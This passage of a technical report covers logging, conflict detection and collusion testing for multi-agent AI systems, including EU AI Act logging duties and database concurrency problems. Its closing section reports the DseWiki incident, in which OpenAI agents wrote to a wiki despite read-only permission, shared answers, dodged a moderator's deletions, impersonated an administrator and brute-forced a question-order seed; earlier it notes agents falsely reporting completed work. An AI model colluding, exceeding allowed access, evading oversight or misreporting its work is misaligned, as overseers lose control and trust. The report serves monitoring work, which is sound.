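Here x_j(a) measures how well token j fits agent a's key, and w is the number of tokens in the window. The score f(t,a) is the average fit over the window that starts at token t. The auditor divides the text where the pattern of scores changes and assigns each part to the agent with the best score.

Nian and colleagues tested the method on text from groups of four to six agents. It assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the correct agent, compared with 74% to 84% for two existing watermarking methods they adapted to the task. Ordinary language models given only the text identified the correct agent for 19% to 32% of tokens, and with six agents they did only slightly better than guessing. The hidden pattern made no statistically significant difference to accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

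The researchers also tried three methods of failure attribution, or identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure. With complete transcripts, these methods found the responsible agent in 35% to 54% of cases. After the researchers removed the agents' names, the figure fell to 4% or less. Recovering the names from the hidden pattern raised it to between 22% and 24%, but an investigator who relied on this would still blame the wrong agent more than three times in four.

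The method works only if every agent adds its pattern when it writes. Adding the pattern requires control over how the model chooses tokens, which a company that rents a model from another firm may not have. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and Nian and colleagues did not study agents that deliberately remove or forge it. A very short entry, such as "$3,000" in a spreadsheet, contains too few tokens to score.

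The results also describe authorship more than interaction, because they show whose text follows whose in the final document, which may not match who communicated with whom. If one agent gave another a false figure to include in a report, the pattern would identify only the agent that wrote the report.

### The EU AI Act and logging standards

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review lists systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The requirement would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that buys printers.

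In the text adopted in 2024, three articles deal with these logs:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, and events needed to monitor the system once it is in use.
- Article 19 requires providers, which develop the systems and put them on the market, to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months.
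- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers.

The duties to keep logs apply only to logs under the organisation's control. If other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, sets a different retention period, that period applies instead. Under the Act, an organisation that uses a system under its own authority is a deployer, even if a vendor runs the software and holds the logs. A deployer whose vendor holds the logs should make sure its contract gives it access to those it may need.

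An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. The amendment also changed other provisions, so organisations preparing for these dates should check the six-month minimum against the amended Act.

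None of the three articles specifically requires records of interactions between agents, but Article 12 could cover an interaction that is relevant to a risk. Suppose a scheduling agent writes "manager prefers younger candidates" in a shared file, and a screening agent reads it before ranking job applicants. The screening agent's log should arguably include that read, because it could help explain discrimination. However, Article 12 does not require two companies to keep logs that an investigator can join together.

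Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that a related European standard, EN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage of consultation. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard as providing requirements for logging events in AI systems and a model for organising the information, so it covers AI systems in general, not only agents.

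VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, outlines the topics in the draft European standard, including choosing which events to log based on risk, monitoring by deployers, and special rules for remote biometric identification. The draft distinguishes changes inside a system from changes in its users or environment. Another agent might count as part of the environment, but the outline does not mention interactions between agents.

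The European standard could become important because of Article 40 of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. If the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a high-risk system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the technical requirements the standard covers. This could help a provider show that it complies with Article 12. The presumption doesn't extend to the log-keeping duties in Articles 19 and 26, which are in a different section of the Act.

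Data protection law mainly limits what organisations can keep. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's logs may count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example if the agent can open files that identify people. The GDPR requires an organisation to have a specific purpose for personal data, to collect only what it needs for that purpose, and to keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It sets no general retention period in days and does not specifically require organisations to record interactions. A company would find it hard to justify keeping every message in case it becomes useful. Keeping messages to find the cause of overspending in the current quarter would be easier to justify, because that purpose is specific and ends when the cause is found.

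### Privacy and access

Detailed records raise a strong privacy objection even where the law allows them. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agents becomes almost equivalent to information about the person. Agents may also be easier to monitor than people, because a few deployers handle so much of their activity. Governments or deployers could use the records for surveillance. Interaction records also describe at least two parties, and the other party's users may never have agreed to the company's logging.

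One response is to monitor in real time and store nothing. Chan and colleagues point out that some cloud providers offer this to business customers, but it leaves investigators little to examine if a problem emerges later. Even a service sold as "no logging" may keep logs for a while, as Google's did for 72 hours.

Most of the other replies limit who can see the records and in how much detail. Chan and colleagues distinguish between aggregated, de-identified and identifiable data. They also distinguish full access from access through approved searches or on request. A marketplace could combine these levels as follows:

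| Reader | What the reader sees | How the reader gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator watching for price collusion | Averages and correlations across sellers | Regular reports |
| Analyst looking for unusual relations | Individual records with names replaced by codes | Approved searches |
| Investigator of a specific incident | Named agents and users, with the content of messages | A request with reasons, approved by an independent person |

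Aggregation protects individuals best in large groups. If a report gives the total sales of a market with only two sellers, each can subtract its own sales to find the other's. Chan and colleagues mention differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise so that any one record has little effect on the published result. The noise can also hide a real pattern if the group is small.

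Replacing names with codes gives interaction records only limited protection, because the pattern of contacts can identify someone. If only one company buys printers from a certain supplier every Monday, anyone who knows this can recognise its agent in the records without a name. Analysts also sometimes need real identities. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information about traders above a certain size to combine their activity across accounts and brokers. A company would need similar information to detect one user splitting an order among several agents.

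Access on request gives investigators the detail they need without opening every record to every employee. It works only if the person who approves requests is willing to refuse them. The company should also record each access in a log that the people who read the records can't edit.

Deleting logs early reduces the damage from a leak or later misuse, but it can destroy evidence of harms that appear late. A reasonable compromise is to delete message content sooner than records of who interacted and when. Where the AI Act applies, the company must still keep the required logs for the minimum period.

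The company can delete content without breaking the hash chain if it stores the content outside the chain and includes only a hash of the content combined with a long random number. When the retention period ends, it deletes both the content and the random number. The chain remains valid, and without the random number nobody can test guesses about the content against the hash. Names and other personal details should also be stored outside the chain, because removing anything written directly into it would break the chain and look like tampering.

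## Detecting and resolving conflicts between agents

Two agents are in conflict when their actions or plans, taken together, would break a stated condition. For the shared office budget, the condition is that orders must not exceed the balance. An organisation has to write its conditions down first, because software can't detect a breach of an unspecified condition.

### Four kinds of conflict

Agents can conflict over data, limited resources, plans or instructions. Conflicts over instructions arise when agents act for different people or organisations, known as their principals.

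| Conflict over | Example | Condition that breaks | Record that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Two agents edit one document, and the later save erases the earlier edit | Every save builds on the latest version | The version each agent read and the version it replaced |
| A limited resource | Two agents together order more than the budget allows | Total use stays within the amount available | Each agent's reads of the amount left, and everything charged to it |
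| Plans | One agent renames part of a program while another writes code that uses the old name | What a plan assumes is still true when the agent carries it out | Each agent's plan, what it read, and a test of the combined result |
| Instructions | The IT department tells its agent to replace the printers this week, and the finance department tells its agent to block all purchases until next month | One course of action can satisfy both instructions | Each instruction, who gave it, and that person's authority |

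In the example of the printers and the maintenance contract, the overwritten balance was a conflict over data, and the overspending was a conflict over a limited resource. Preventing the overwrite would have left a correct balance of −$3,000, but the company would still have overspent.

Plans can conflict even when one agent tries to prevent it. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how agents interfere with each other, describes a case in which agent A sends a plan, agent B sends a correction, and agent C starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. A log of sent messages could show that B sent the correction before C started, so the log also needs to include when C received it.

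Agents can conflict because their instructions are incompatible, even when their information is up to date. If the IT department's agent orders printers, the finance department's agent cancels the order, and the IT department's agent orders them again, both agents are doing what their principals asked. An analyst who sees agents repeatedly reversing each other's actions should compare their instructions.

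### Lost updates

Suppose two agents are editing a company's list of approved suppliers. Both read version 7. Agent A adds a supplier and saves the list as version 8. Agent B, still working from version 7, corrects a phone number and saves its copy over version 8. The list now has the right phone number but not the new supplier. Database engineers call this a lost update.

The computer that hosts the list can prevent this by comparing the version an agent read with the current version before accepting a save:

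| Step | Version the agent read | Current version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saves its copy | 7 | 7 | Accepted as version 8 |
| B saves its copy | 7 | 8 | Refused |
| B reads version 8, corrects the phone number again and saves | 8 | 8 | Accepted as version 9 |

The host has to compare and save in a single step. If it checked both agents' copies before saving either, both would match version 7 and one update would still be lost. If the host doesn't compare versions, an analyst can still find lost updates later from the version numbers in the interaction records, as with the office budget.

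Matching version numbers don't prove that an agent took the other agent's change into account. After the refusal, B could read version 8 and then save its old text anyway. The host would accept it, and the new supplier would disappear from the document. For important documents, the software should also check whether the text that A added is still there.

Lost updates are a particular risk for agents built on language models because these agents are slow. Yang and colleagues point out that such an agent can reason for seconds or minutes between reading and writing, while a tool usually acts in a fraction of a second. Other agents can change a file several times while one agent is still reasoning from an old version.

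### Write skew

Some conflicts don't show up in a log of writes. Suppose a budget of $10,000 has $6,000 already spent, with each purchase on its own line. Two agents read the total at the same time, and each wants to spend $3,000. Each calculates a new total of $9,000, which is within the budget. One adds its purchase on line 12 and the other on line 13. The writes don't overlap, but the total is now $12,000, which is $2,000 over budget.

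A version check on each line would accept both purchases, because neither agent overwrote anything. Database theory calls this write skew. It can occur when two agents work concurrently (neither has seen the other's change) and three things are true:

$$R_A \cap W_B \neq \varnothing, \qquad R_B \cap W_A \neq \varnothing, \qquad W_A \cap W_B = \varnothing$$

Here R_A and W_A are the sets of items that agent A read and wrote, and R_B and W_B are the corresponding sets for agent B. In words, each agent read an item the other changed, but they changed different items. Both agents read every line to get the total, but one wrote only line 12 and the other only line 13.

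The log must include reads as well as writes. The writes show that the company spent $12,000, but not whether the agents ignored the limit or relied on an outdated total, and the two problems have different remedies. To prevent the later purchase, the software also has to detect that the agent's total is out of date.

The record of a read has to cover everything the agent relied on. In this case, the log should record that each agent read the whole spending column. Line 13 was empty when the agents read the total, so the test would miss the conflict if the log listed only the lines that contained purchases.

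When the three conditions hold, an overspend is possible but not certain. If each agent had spent $1,000, the conditions would still have held, but the total would have been only $8,000. A stricter test is whether the agents could have produced the same result by working one after the other. In the $3,000 example they could not, because whichever agent went second would have read a total of $9,000 and not placed its order. Database engineers call a result that passes this test serializable.

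Keeping the budget in a database doesn't automatically prevent write skew. Many databases use snapshot isolation, which lets each user read from a fixed copy of the data and checks only for conflicting writes. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) notes that this prevents lost updates, but *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* points out that it allows write skew. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) illustrates write skew with a hospital that has two doctors on call. Two users each check that both doctors are available, and each takes a different doctor off the rota, which leaves nobody on call.

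*Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes a current Amazon database that supports only snapshot isolation. It recommends arranging the data so that two users can't break a business rule without writing to the same item. The company could do this by adding a "total spent" cell that every agent must update when it buys something. Both agents would then try to change the same cell, and an ordinary version check would refuse the later change.

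In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed a similar conflict between two agents working on a live computer system. Agent A had to find and repair every service that was running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to make a trial copy of one service. Agent A listed the services before the copy existed, and Agent B copied the service before Agent A had repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the copy still ran the faulty version and would have caused trouble once it began serving users. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the right version.

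Recording every read is difficult because agents often search whole folders or code collections. *S-Bus* (2026) presents a system that uses each agent's web traffic to reconstruct what the agent read, but Lyu and colleagues note that the system missed 74% of reads in its coding test. Most overlaps between such broad reads and other agents' changes are also harmless. A company can start by requiring agents to use a logging tool for the reads that its stated conditions depend on, such as every read of a budget.

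### How often coding agents conflict

The best data on conflicts between agents come from programming, where version-control software keeps a history of every change. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code, that coding agents made in 2,807 projects. In 40.2% of the projects, at least two of these pull requests were open at the same time.

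Xu and colleagues then took one overlapping pair from each of 747 projects and tried to merge the two changes with Git, the standard version-control program. They could test 716 of the pairs. The changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same coding product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. In about 42% of the conflicts, either one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited, or both had created different files with the same name.

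The higher rate may not be due to the use of different products. Only 122 projects had overlapping pull requests from different products, and those projects may be larger or busier than the rest.

Git detects a conflict only when changes clash in the text or over whether a file should exist. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example that it would not detect. One agent makes a shop's software keep a temporary copy of each price, and makes the existing price-update function clear that copy. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once but doesn't clear the copies. Each change works on its own, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict. But after a bulk update changes a price from $100 to $80, the shop still shows $100.

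To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues counted cases where a test passed with each agent's change alone but failed with the two combined. They found one such case in 834 runs on 417 pairs of tasks from Django, a widely used web framework. When they deliberately changed functions that the other agent needed, they found conflicts in 105 of 108 runs (97%).

Neither figure measures how often agents' changes conflict in everyday work. The Django tasks came from changes that developers had already reviewed and accepted, so the developers may have removed any conflicts between them, while the 97% comes from tasks designed to cause conflicts. An organisation measuring its own rate should keep each change as the agent first wrote it and run the same tests on each change alone as on the combination. Xia and colleagues at first ran fewer tests on the single changes, so some faults in a single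 change looked like conflicts between agents.

### Declaring intentions before acting

An organisation can prevent some conflicts by having agents declare what they are about to do. Software then compares the declarations before the agents act. A declaration should include the intended action, what the agent will read and change, any limited resource it will use, and when the declaration expires.

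For the budget with $6,000 spent, the process could go like this:

1. Agent A declares an order for $3,000. The software adds this to the $6,000, gets $9,000 and approves the order.
2. Agent B declares an order for $3,000. The software counts A's order even though A has not placed it yet, gets $12,000 and refuses.
3. A places its order, and the software replaces the declaration with the actual purchase. If A crashes before ordering, the declaration expires and the $3,000 becomes available again.

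The software must process declarations one at a time. If it checked both declarations against the original $6,000, it would approve them both and reproduce the write skew.

Software engineers had tools for detecting and avoiding conflicts before language-model agents existed. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) mentions Palantír, which shows programmers their conflicts before they combine their work, and Cassandra, which schedules tasks to reduce expected conflicts. *CodeCRDT* (2025) describes a rule requiring language-model agents to claim a task before starting it, so that no two agents do the same task. Across 600 trials, its automatic merging gave every agent the same final text, but the agents' code was sometimes incompatible.

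*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on declarations that agents make in their own words. In its 652 tasks, two agents each added a feature to the same program, working on separate copies and able to message each other. When an agent's first message contained a plan, the changes conflicted 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% when it did not. The researchers did not assign agents to plan early, so some of the difference may have other causes, but it appeared at seven of eight levels of difficulty.

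Allowing messages reduced conflicts but made no statistically significant difference to how often the combined program worked. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. A declaration like "I will edit lines 100 to 104" can prevent overlapping edits, but the other agent also needs to know what the new code will do.

Xia and colleagues tested a more informative message. Before an agent started work, they gave it a short description of the other side's finished change, such as a function's new name. This prevented the conflict in 89 of 108 runs (82%). The researchers generated the description from the change itself, so it was complete and accurate. Descriptions that agents write of unfinished work will probably prevent fewer conflicts.

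Agents also don't always do what they say they will. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 32% of the failures to this. In one run, an agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the combined program. In another 42% of the failures, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. Software therefore has to compare what each agent declared with what it did, and hold back any action that conflicts with another agent's declaration.

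### Aircraft separation as a precedent

Air traffic control is a mature system for preventing conflicts before they happen. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers, sets minimum horizontal distances between aircraft on radar:

| Situation | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Around an airport, less than 40 nautical miles from a single radar antenna | 3 nautical miles |
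| Around an airport, 40 nautical miles or more from the antenna | 5 nautical miles |
| Between airports, below about 60,000 feet | 5 nautical miles, or 3 in some areas with good radar coverage |
| Between airports, at about 60,000 feet or above | 10 nautical miles |

Aircraft can be closer horizontally if they are far enough apart in height. The aviation magazine Flying gives 1,000 feet as a standard vertical separation.

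The minimum separation between aircraft around an airport is larger further from the radar antenna, presumably because the radar is less precise there. A monitor for software agents can use a similar margin to allow for outdated information. If its record of the account balance may be five minutes old, and agents can spend up to $500 in that time, it should keep $500 in reserve.

The FAA also has a rule for controllers of neighbouring airspace who have not coordinated. Each keeps aircraft at least half the minimum distance from the boundary, so two aircraft on opposite sides are still far enough apart. Agents with a shared budget could similarly divide what is left. With $4,000 remaining, each would get $2,000. They couldn't overspend, but neither could place its $3,000 order, even though the budget could have paid for one.

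Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, that works independently of controllers. Suchy's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (2024) explains that it checks nearby aircraft every second and gives two levels of warning. A traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach and helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach and gives them a maneuver to avoid it, such as a climb. Warning times are longer at higher altitudes. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their advice so that the aircraft don't, for example, both climb and collide.

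When a resolution advisory contradicts the controller's instructions, pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once they report the advisory, the controller must stop giving them instructions until the danger is over. Pilots and controllers therefore know in advance which instruction takes priority. A company could likewise decide before any dispute that a spending freeze overrides a purchase request.

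The system doesn't take pilots' intentions into account, which causes unnecessary alerts. Suppose one aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute and its pilot plans to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. When it is still 1,500 feet below, the system calculates that it will reach the other's altitude in 30 seconds. If the aircraft are also close enough horizontally, this can trigger an alert even though the pilot is about to level off. A declared plan would show that there is no conflict.

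Plans written as text are much harder to compare than flight paths. "Order printers for London" and "order printers for Leeds" have almost identical wording but may be compatible. "Rename the price function" and "add a discount page" share hardly any words, but they conflict if the discount page uses that function. No minimum difference in wording separates safe pairs of plans from dangerous ones, so software has to compare the files, money and assumptions that each plan depends on.

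Aircraft also give warning by the way they move, because radar can follow an aircraft even if its pilot says nothing, and an aircraft can't suddenly appear ten miles away. But an agent can place an order within a second, and nobody knows its plan unless it declares one. Other agents can get 20 seconds of warning only if the software delays the action for 20 seconds.

### Ways to resolve a conflict

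Once software or a person has found a conflict, there are several ways to resolve it. In a deadlock, agents wait for each other and none can continue.

| Method | Main cost | Deadlock risk | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks and leases: one agent at a time uses the resource | Other agents wait | High if agents need several resources, lower with leases | Little to reverse, unless breaking a deadlock means undoing work |
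| Abort and retry: software cancels work that relied on outdated information | Repeated work | None, but agents can keep cancelling each other | Requires work that the software can discard or undo |
| Merging: agents work on separate copies, which software combines | Testing and repairs | None while agents work separately | Easy until the merge, harder once others use the result |
| Fixed priority: the higher-ranking agent or instruction prevails | Lower-ranking work may never finish | None if the ranking is clear | The lower-ranking agent may have to undo an action |
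| Negotiation: agents agree on a solution | Messages and time | Agents may wait for replies that never come | Easy if they agree before acting |
| Human decision: a person with authority over both sides decides | Staff time and delay | Agents stop until the person answers | Easy if the agents wait, otherwise depends on the action |

Locks cause a deadlock when two agents each hold something the other needs. If one agent has locked the budget and needs the supplier list, while another has locked the list and needs the budget, both will wait forever. *DPBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on a well-known version of this problem, in which philosophers around a table each need two forks but share them with their neighbours. If everybody picks up one fork and waits for the other, nobody eats. The usual solution is to make all agents lock resources in the same order, such as the budget before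 the supplier list, but this is harder when agents discover what they need as they work.

A lease is a lock that expires, so a crashed agent can't block the others forever. A slow agent may still try to write after its lease has run out and another agent has taken over. The host can reject these late writes by giving each new lease a higher number and refusing any write that carries an older one.

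Negotiation is flexible but unreliable. Khatua and colleagues saw it succeed when one agent offered complete alternatives, each stating what both agents would do, so the other agent only had to choose one. Such successes were rare. Agents can also agree on something their principals wouldn't want. In July 2026, agents made coordination rules for themselves during an attack.

Conflicting instructions usually need a human decision. The IT and finance departments' agents could find a compromise, such as ordering the printers now and paying next month, but neither has the authority to lift the spending freeze. The request for a decision should go to somebody responsible for both departments and list the two instructions, what each agent has already done, and which actions can still be reversed.

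### Experiments with locking, isolation and merging

Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on ten pairs of tasks, half of them office work and half repairs to computer systems. They designed each pair so that the agents would conflict, and ran it ten times with each method. They counted a run as correct if its result could have come from the agents working one after the other.

| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Tokens used compared with taking turns | Main problem |
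|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | Only 13% of runs were correct |
| Locking | 1.04 times | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Abort and retry | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 aborts per run |
| Notify and repair | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | Agents misjudged a notification in 5 of 100 runs |

Locking and abort-and-retry produced far more correct runs than no coordination, but they removed almost all the benefit of working in parallel. Agents read so much at the start that they soon blocked each other, and every abort threw away minutes of work.

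In notify-and-repair, Lyu and colleagues' own method, the software puts the agents in a fixed order at the start and lets them work without waiting. If an agent changes something that a later one has read, the software notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only what it affects. In the case with the faulty trial copy, the software notified B, which changed the copy's software version without rebuilding the rest. That run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 53.1 for locking and 63.7 for abort-and-retry.

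The fixed order prevents endless corrections. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. If each reacted to every change by the other, they would never stop. With a fixed order, the earlier agent sets its value once and only the later one adjusts.

These results come from pairs of agents in severe conflict, so locking may add much less overhead when agents rarely need the same things. Notify-and-repair also depends on agents using tools that declare what they read and change, and on the agents correctly judging whether a change matters.

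For code, the usual alternative is to isolate the agents by giving each its own copy. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) explains that conflicts then surface at the merge, where standard tools can detect them, instead of during the work, when agents could silently damage each other's files.

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested whether separate copies are necessary or whether it is enough to tell agents to stay out of each other's files. A manager agent divided the work in both cases. All the scores below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

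| Task | One agent | Several agents, shared copy | Several agents, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing research papers | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Writing software libraries | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

On the research papers, agents with a shared copy did slightly worse than a single agent. Agents with separate copies scored best on both tasks, but they took about 15% longer than a single agent and cost twice as much on the papers. On the libraries, they took more than twice as long and cost about four times as much.

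Isolating agents does not by itself resolve conflicts. Khatua and colleagues also gave agents separate copies, but pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both parts. The researchers chose features that were likely to overlap and merged the work only at the end, when the agents could no longer repair it. In Geng and Neubig's system, a manager assigned each task only after the work it depended on was ready, and an agent whose change failed to merge had to fix the conflict and try again. Newer models may cooperate better, but they would still need a chance to repair their work after a merge.

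Adding agents can lower performance. On 46 of Khatua and colleagues' tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. When Geng and Neubig had agents write libraries, scores rose as the number of programming agents increased from two to four but fell with eight.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Abort-and-retry and merging work well for code because nobody outside has to use it until it is ready. Many other actions take effect immediately. For example, an agent can't take back an email that a customer has read.

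Before acting, each tool in Lyu and colleagues' system saves what it would need to undo the action, such as a copy of a database it is about to delete. Some actions cannot be undone, including payments and emails to people outside the organisation. The system blocks these until every agent earlier in the fixed order has finished, so that none of them can still change the information the payment or email depends on.

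A company can apply the same principle without this system by leaving irreversible steps until last. The purchasing agent could reserve the money, check the supplier's price and prepare the order, then confirm just before sending it that the reservation still holds. If a conflict appears before the order is sent, the agent only has to delete a draft.

Undoing an action doesn't undo what other agents did in the meantime. Suppose an agent enters a price of $8 instead of $80 and the company corrects it ten minutes later. If a sales agent read the wrong price and quoted it to three customers, correcting the price won't withdraw the quotes. The company could use the records of reads to find which agents saw the $8 price, and those agents' message logs to find which customers to contact.

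## Testing the records for collusion and other group harm

Agents that avoid conflict can still cause harm as a group, for example by colluding on prices. To detect such harm, an analyst needs to know what traces it leaves in the records and how often harmless activity would leave the same traces.

### Traces of group harm

| Harm | What the records contain | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
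| Collusion through messages | Agents offering or accepting help that their deployers did not allow | Permitted teamwork |
| Collusion without messages | Outcomes that favour the group, such as prices that stay high together | Separate responses to the same costs |
| Spreading error | A false claim that agents repeat after reading it in another agent's text | Several agents making the same mistake separately |
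| Forbidden information | An agent using something it had no permitted way to learn | A guess, or a source that both agents may use |
| Overload | Many valid requests to one service in a short time | A surge in ordinary demand |

When an error spreads, agents read it and repeat it, which leaves a chain in the records. Suppose five agents report that a supplier has closed. If four of them read the first agent's note before reporting, the five reports come from one source and don't confirm each other. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents' failures, describes agents sharing libellous claims with each other, which would leave the same kind of chain.

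A deployer can test whether agents share forbidden information by planting some. It could invent a long, random discount code, give it to only one agent, and then search the other agents' logs for it. A match would be strong evidence of a leak, because another agent would be very unlikely to guess the code. The search would miss a hint such as "ask for the bigger discount".

Agents can overload a service without any contact with each other. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) covers an investigation by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI's agents sent the foundation's websites millions of requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to a data service that partly failed in May 2026. The foundation said this traffic may have contributed to the failure, but found no evidence that agents had used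 its systems to coordinate. To detect overload, an analyst has to compare the total traffic from all agents with what the service can handle.

### A permutation test by hand

Collusion is harder to test for because agents working on the same thing often act close together in time even if they ignore each other. A permutation test estimates how often a pattern would arise by chance. The analyst measures the pattern, shuffles the agents' names among the events, and counts how often the shuffled records contain a pattern at least as strong.

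Suppose agents A and B each edit a page twice, in the order A B A B. All three neighbouring pairs of edits are by different agents, which might suggest that the agents are taking turns. Two edits by A and two by B can come in six orders:

| Order | Neighbouring pairs by different agents |
|---|---|
| A A B B | 1 |
| A B A B | 3 |
| A B B A | 2 |
| B A A B | 2 |
| B A B A | 3 |
| B B A A | 1 |

Two of the six orders have three such pairs, so

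$$p = \frac{2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

The p-value is the share of orders that match or exceed the observed result. Four edits in random order would alternate perfectly a third of the time, so four are too few to be good evidence of turn-taking. If the agents alternated for ten edits, only 2 of the 252 possible orders would match, and p would be about 0.008.

A large log has too many possible orders to list, so software tests a random sample of them. For 2,000 shuffles, the usual formula for the p-value is p = (k + 1)/2,001, where k is the number of shuffles whose result matches or exceeds the observed one. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/2,001, or about 0.0005.

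A low p-value means only that the order is unlikely to be random. A scheduler that starts A on the hour and B on the half-hour would also make them alternate perfectly. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that posting on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, followed a daily cycle that reflected the time zones of the agents' human operators. Two agents with operators in the same city would often post close together without any contact. To allow for this, an analyst can shuffle names only among posts from the same hour of the day. The shuffled records then keep each agent's daily cycle, so the cycle can't explain a low p-value.

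### The DseWiki incident

On 4 September 2026, four researchers from the Nightingale Collective published evidence that AI agents had turned a German wiki for software developers into a message board. The researchers were Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. The wiki, DseWiki, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The main events appear in Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*:

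| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test links on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting collections of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices the posts and starts deleting them |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order, and make backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ" |
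| 22 June | Activity drops to zero |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |

The agents answered research questions in several timed rounds. *Немецкая википедия была лишь «верхушкой айсберга»* (2026), a Russian summary of the researchers' report, explains that they sometimes had well under a minute to answer a question after the first. Some agents received questions that others had already answered, so an early agent could post its answer for a later one to submit almost immediately. Agents also tried to predict the next questions. A random-number generator set the order, and one agent tested all four billion of the generator's possible starting values in less than an hour.

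OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the web but not to write to it. But the wiki's old software accepted edits through a type of request that normally only fetches a page. A log that classed every such request as a read would have missed the messages.

The moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created almost 400. The agents also replaced the wiki's front page nine times, and some impersonated an administrator under a nearly identical username.

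The Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, describes how the researchers linked the posts to OpenAI. About half the authors had names that suggested a connection, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Names that agents choose are weak evidence, but server logs also showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the wiki.

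*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) quotes the researchers' definition of collusion, in which agents cooperate to gain an advantage on their task "in a way their developers did not intend". The posts fit this definition well. Agents saved time on a timed task by giving each other answers, which they shared by writing to the internet, something OpenAI had tried to block. The definition doesn't require every participant to benefit, and in at least one case an agent sacrificed its own performance to pass information to another that had fallen behind.

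The researchers were unsure whether the tasks were part of training or testing, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the tasks were ordinary web searches. A deployer therefore can't assume that only agents with dangerous tasks need monitoring for unauthorised communication.

Published counts of the activity differ. Seetharaman and Satter report more than 15,000 edits, and SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. Anyone who quotes a rate from this incident should state which count it is based on.

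### OpenAI's response

Before the report came out, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not respond to findings it had not seen. Unnamed sources told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. The spokesperson denied that OpenAI's legal team had discouraged investigation.

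OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own. *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, a German news agency report, notes that the company did not address the details. OpenAI called the incident misalignment, in which an AI system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. In a statement quoted by CTech, it also argued that the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

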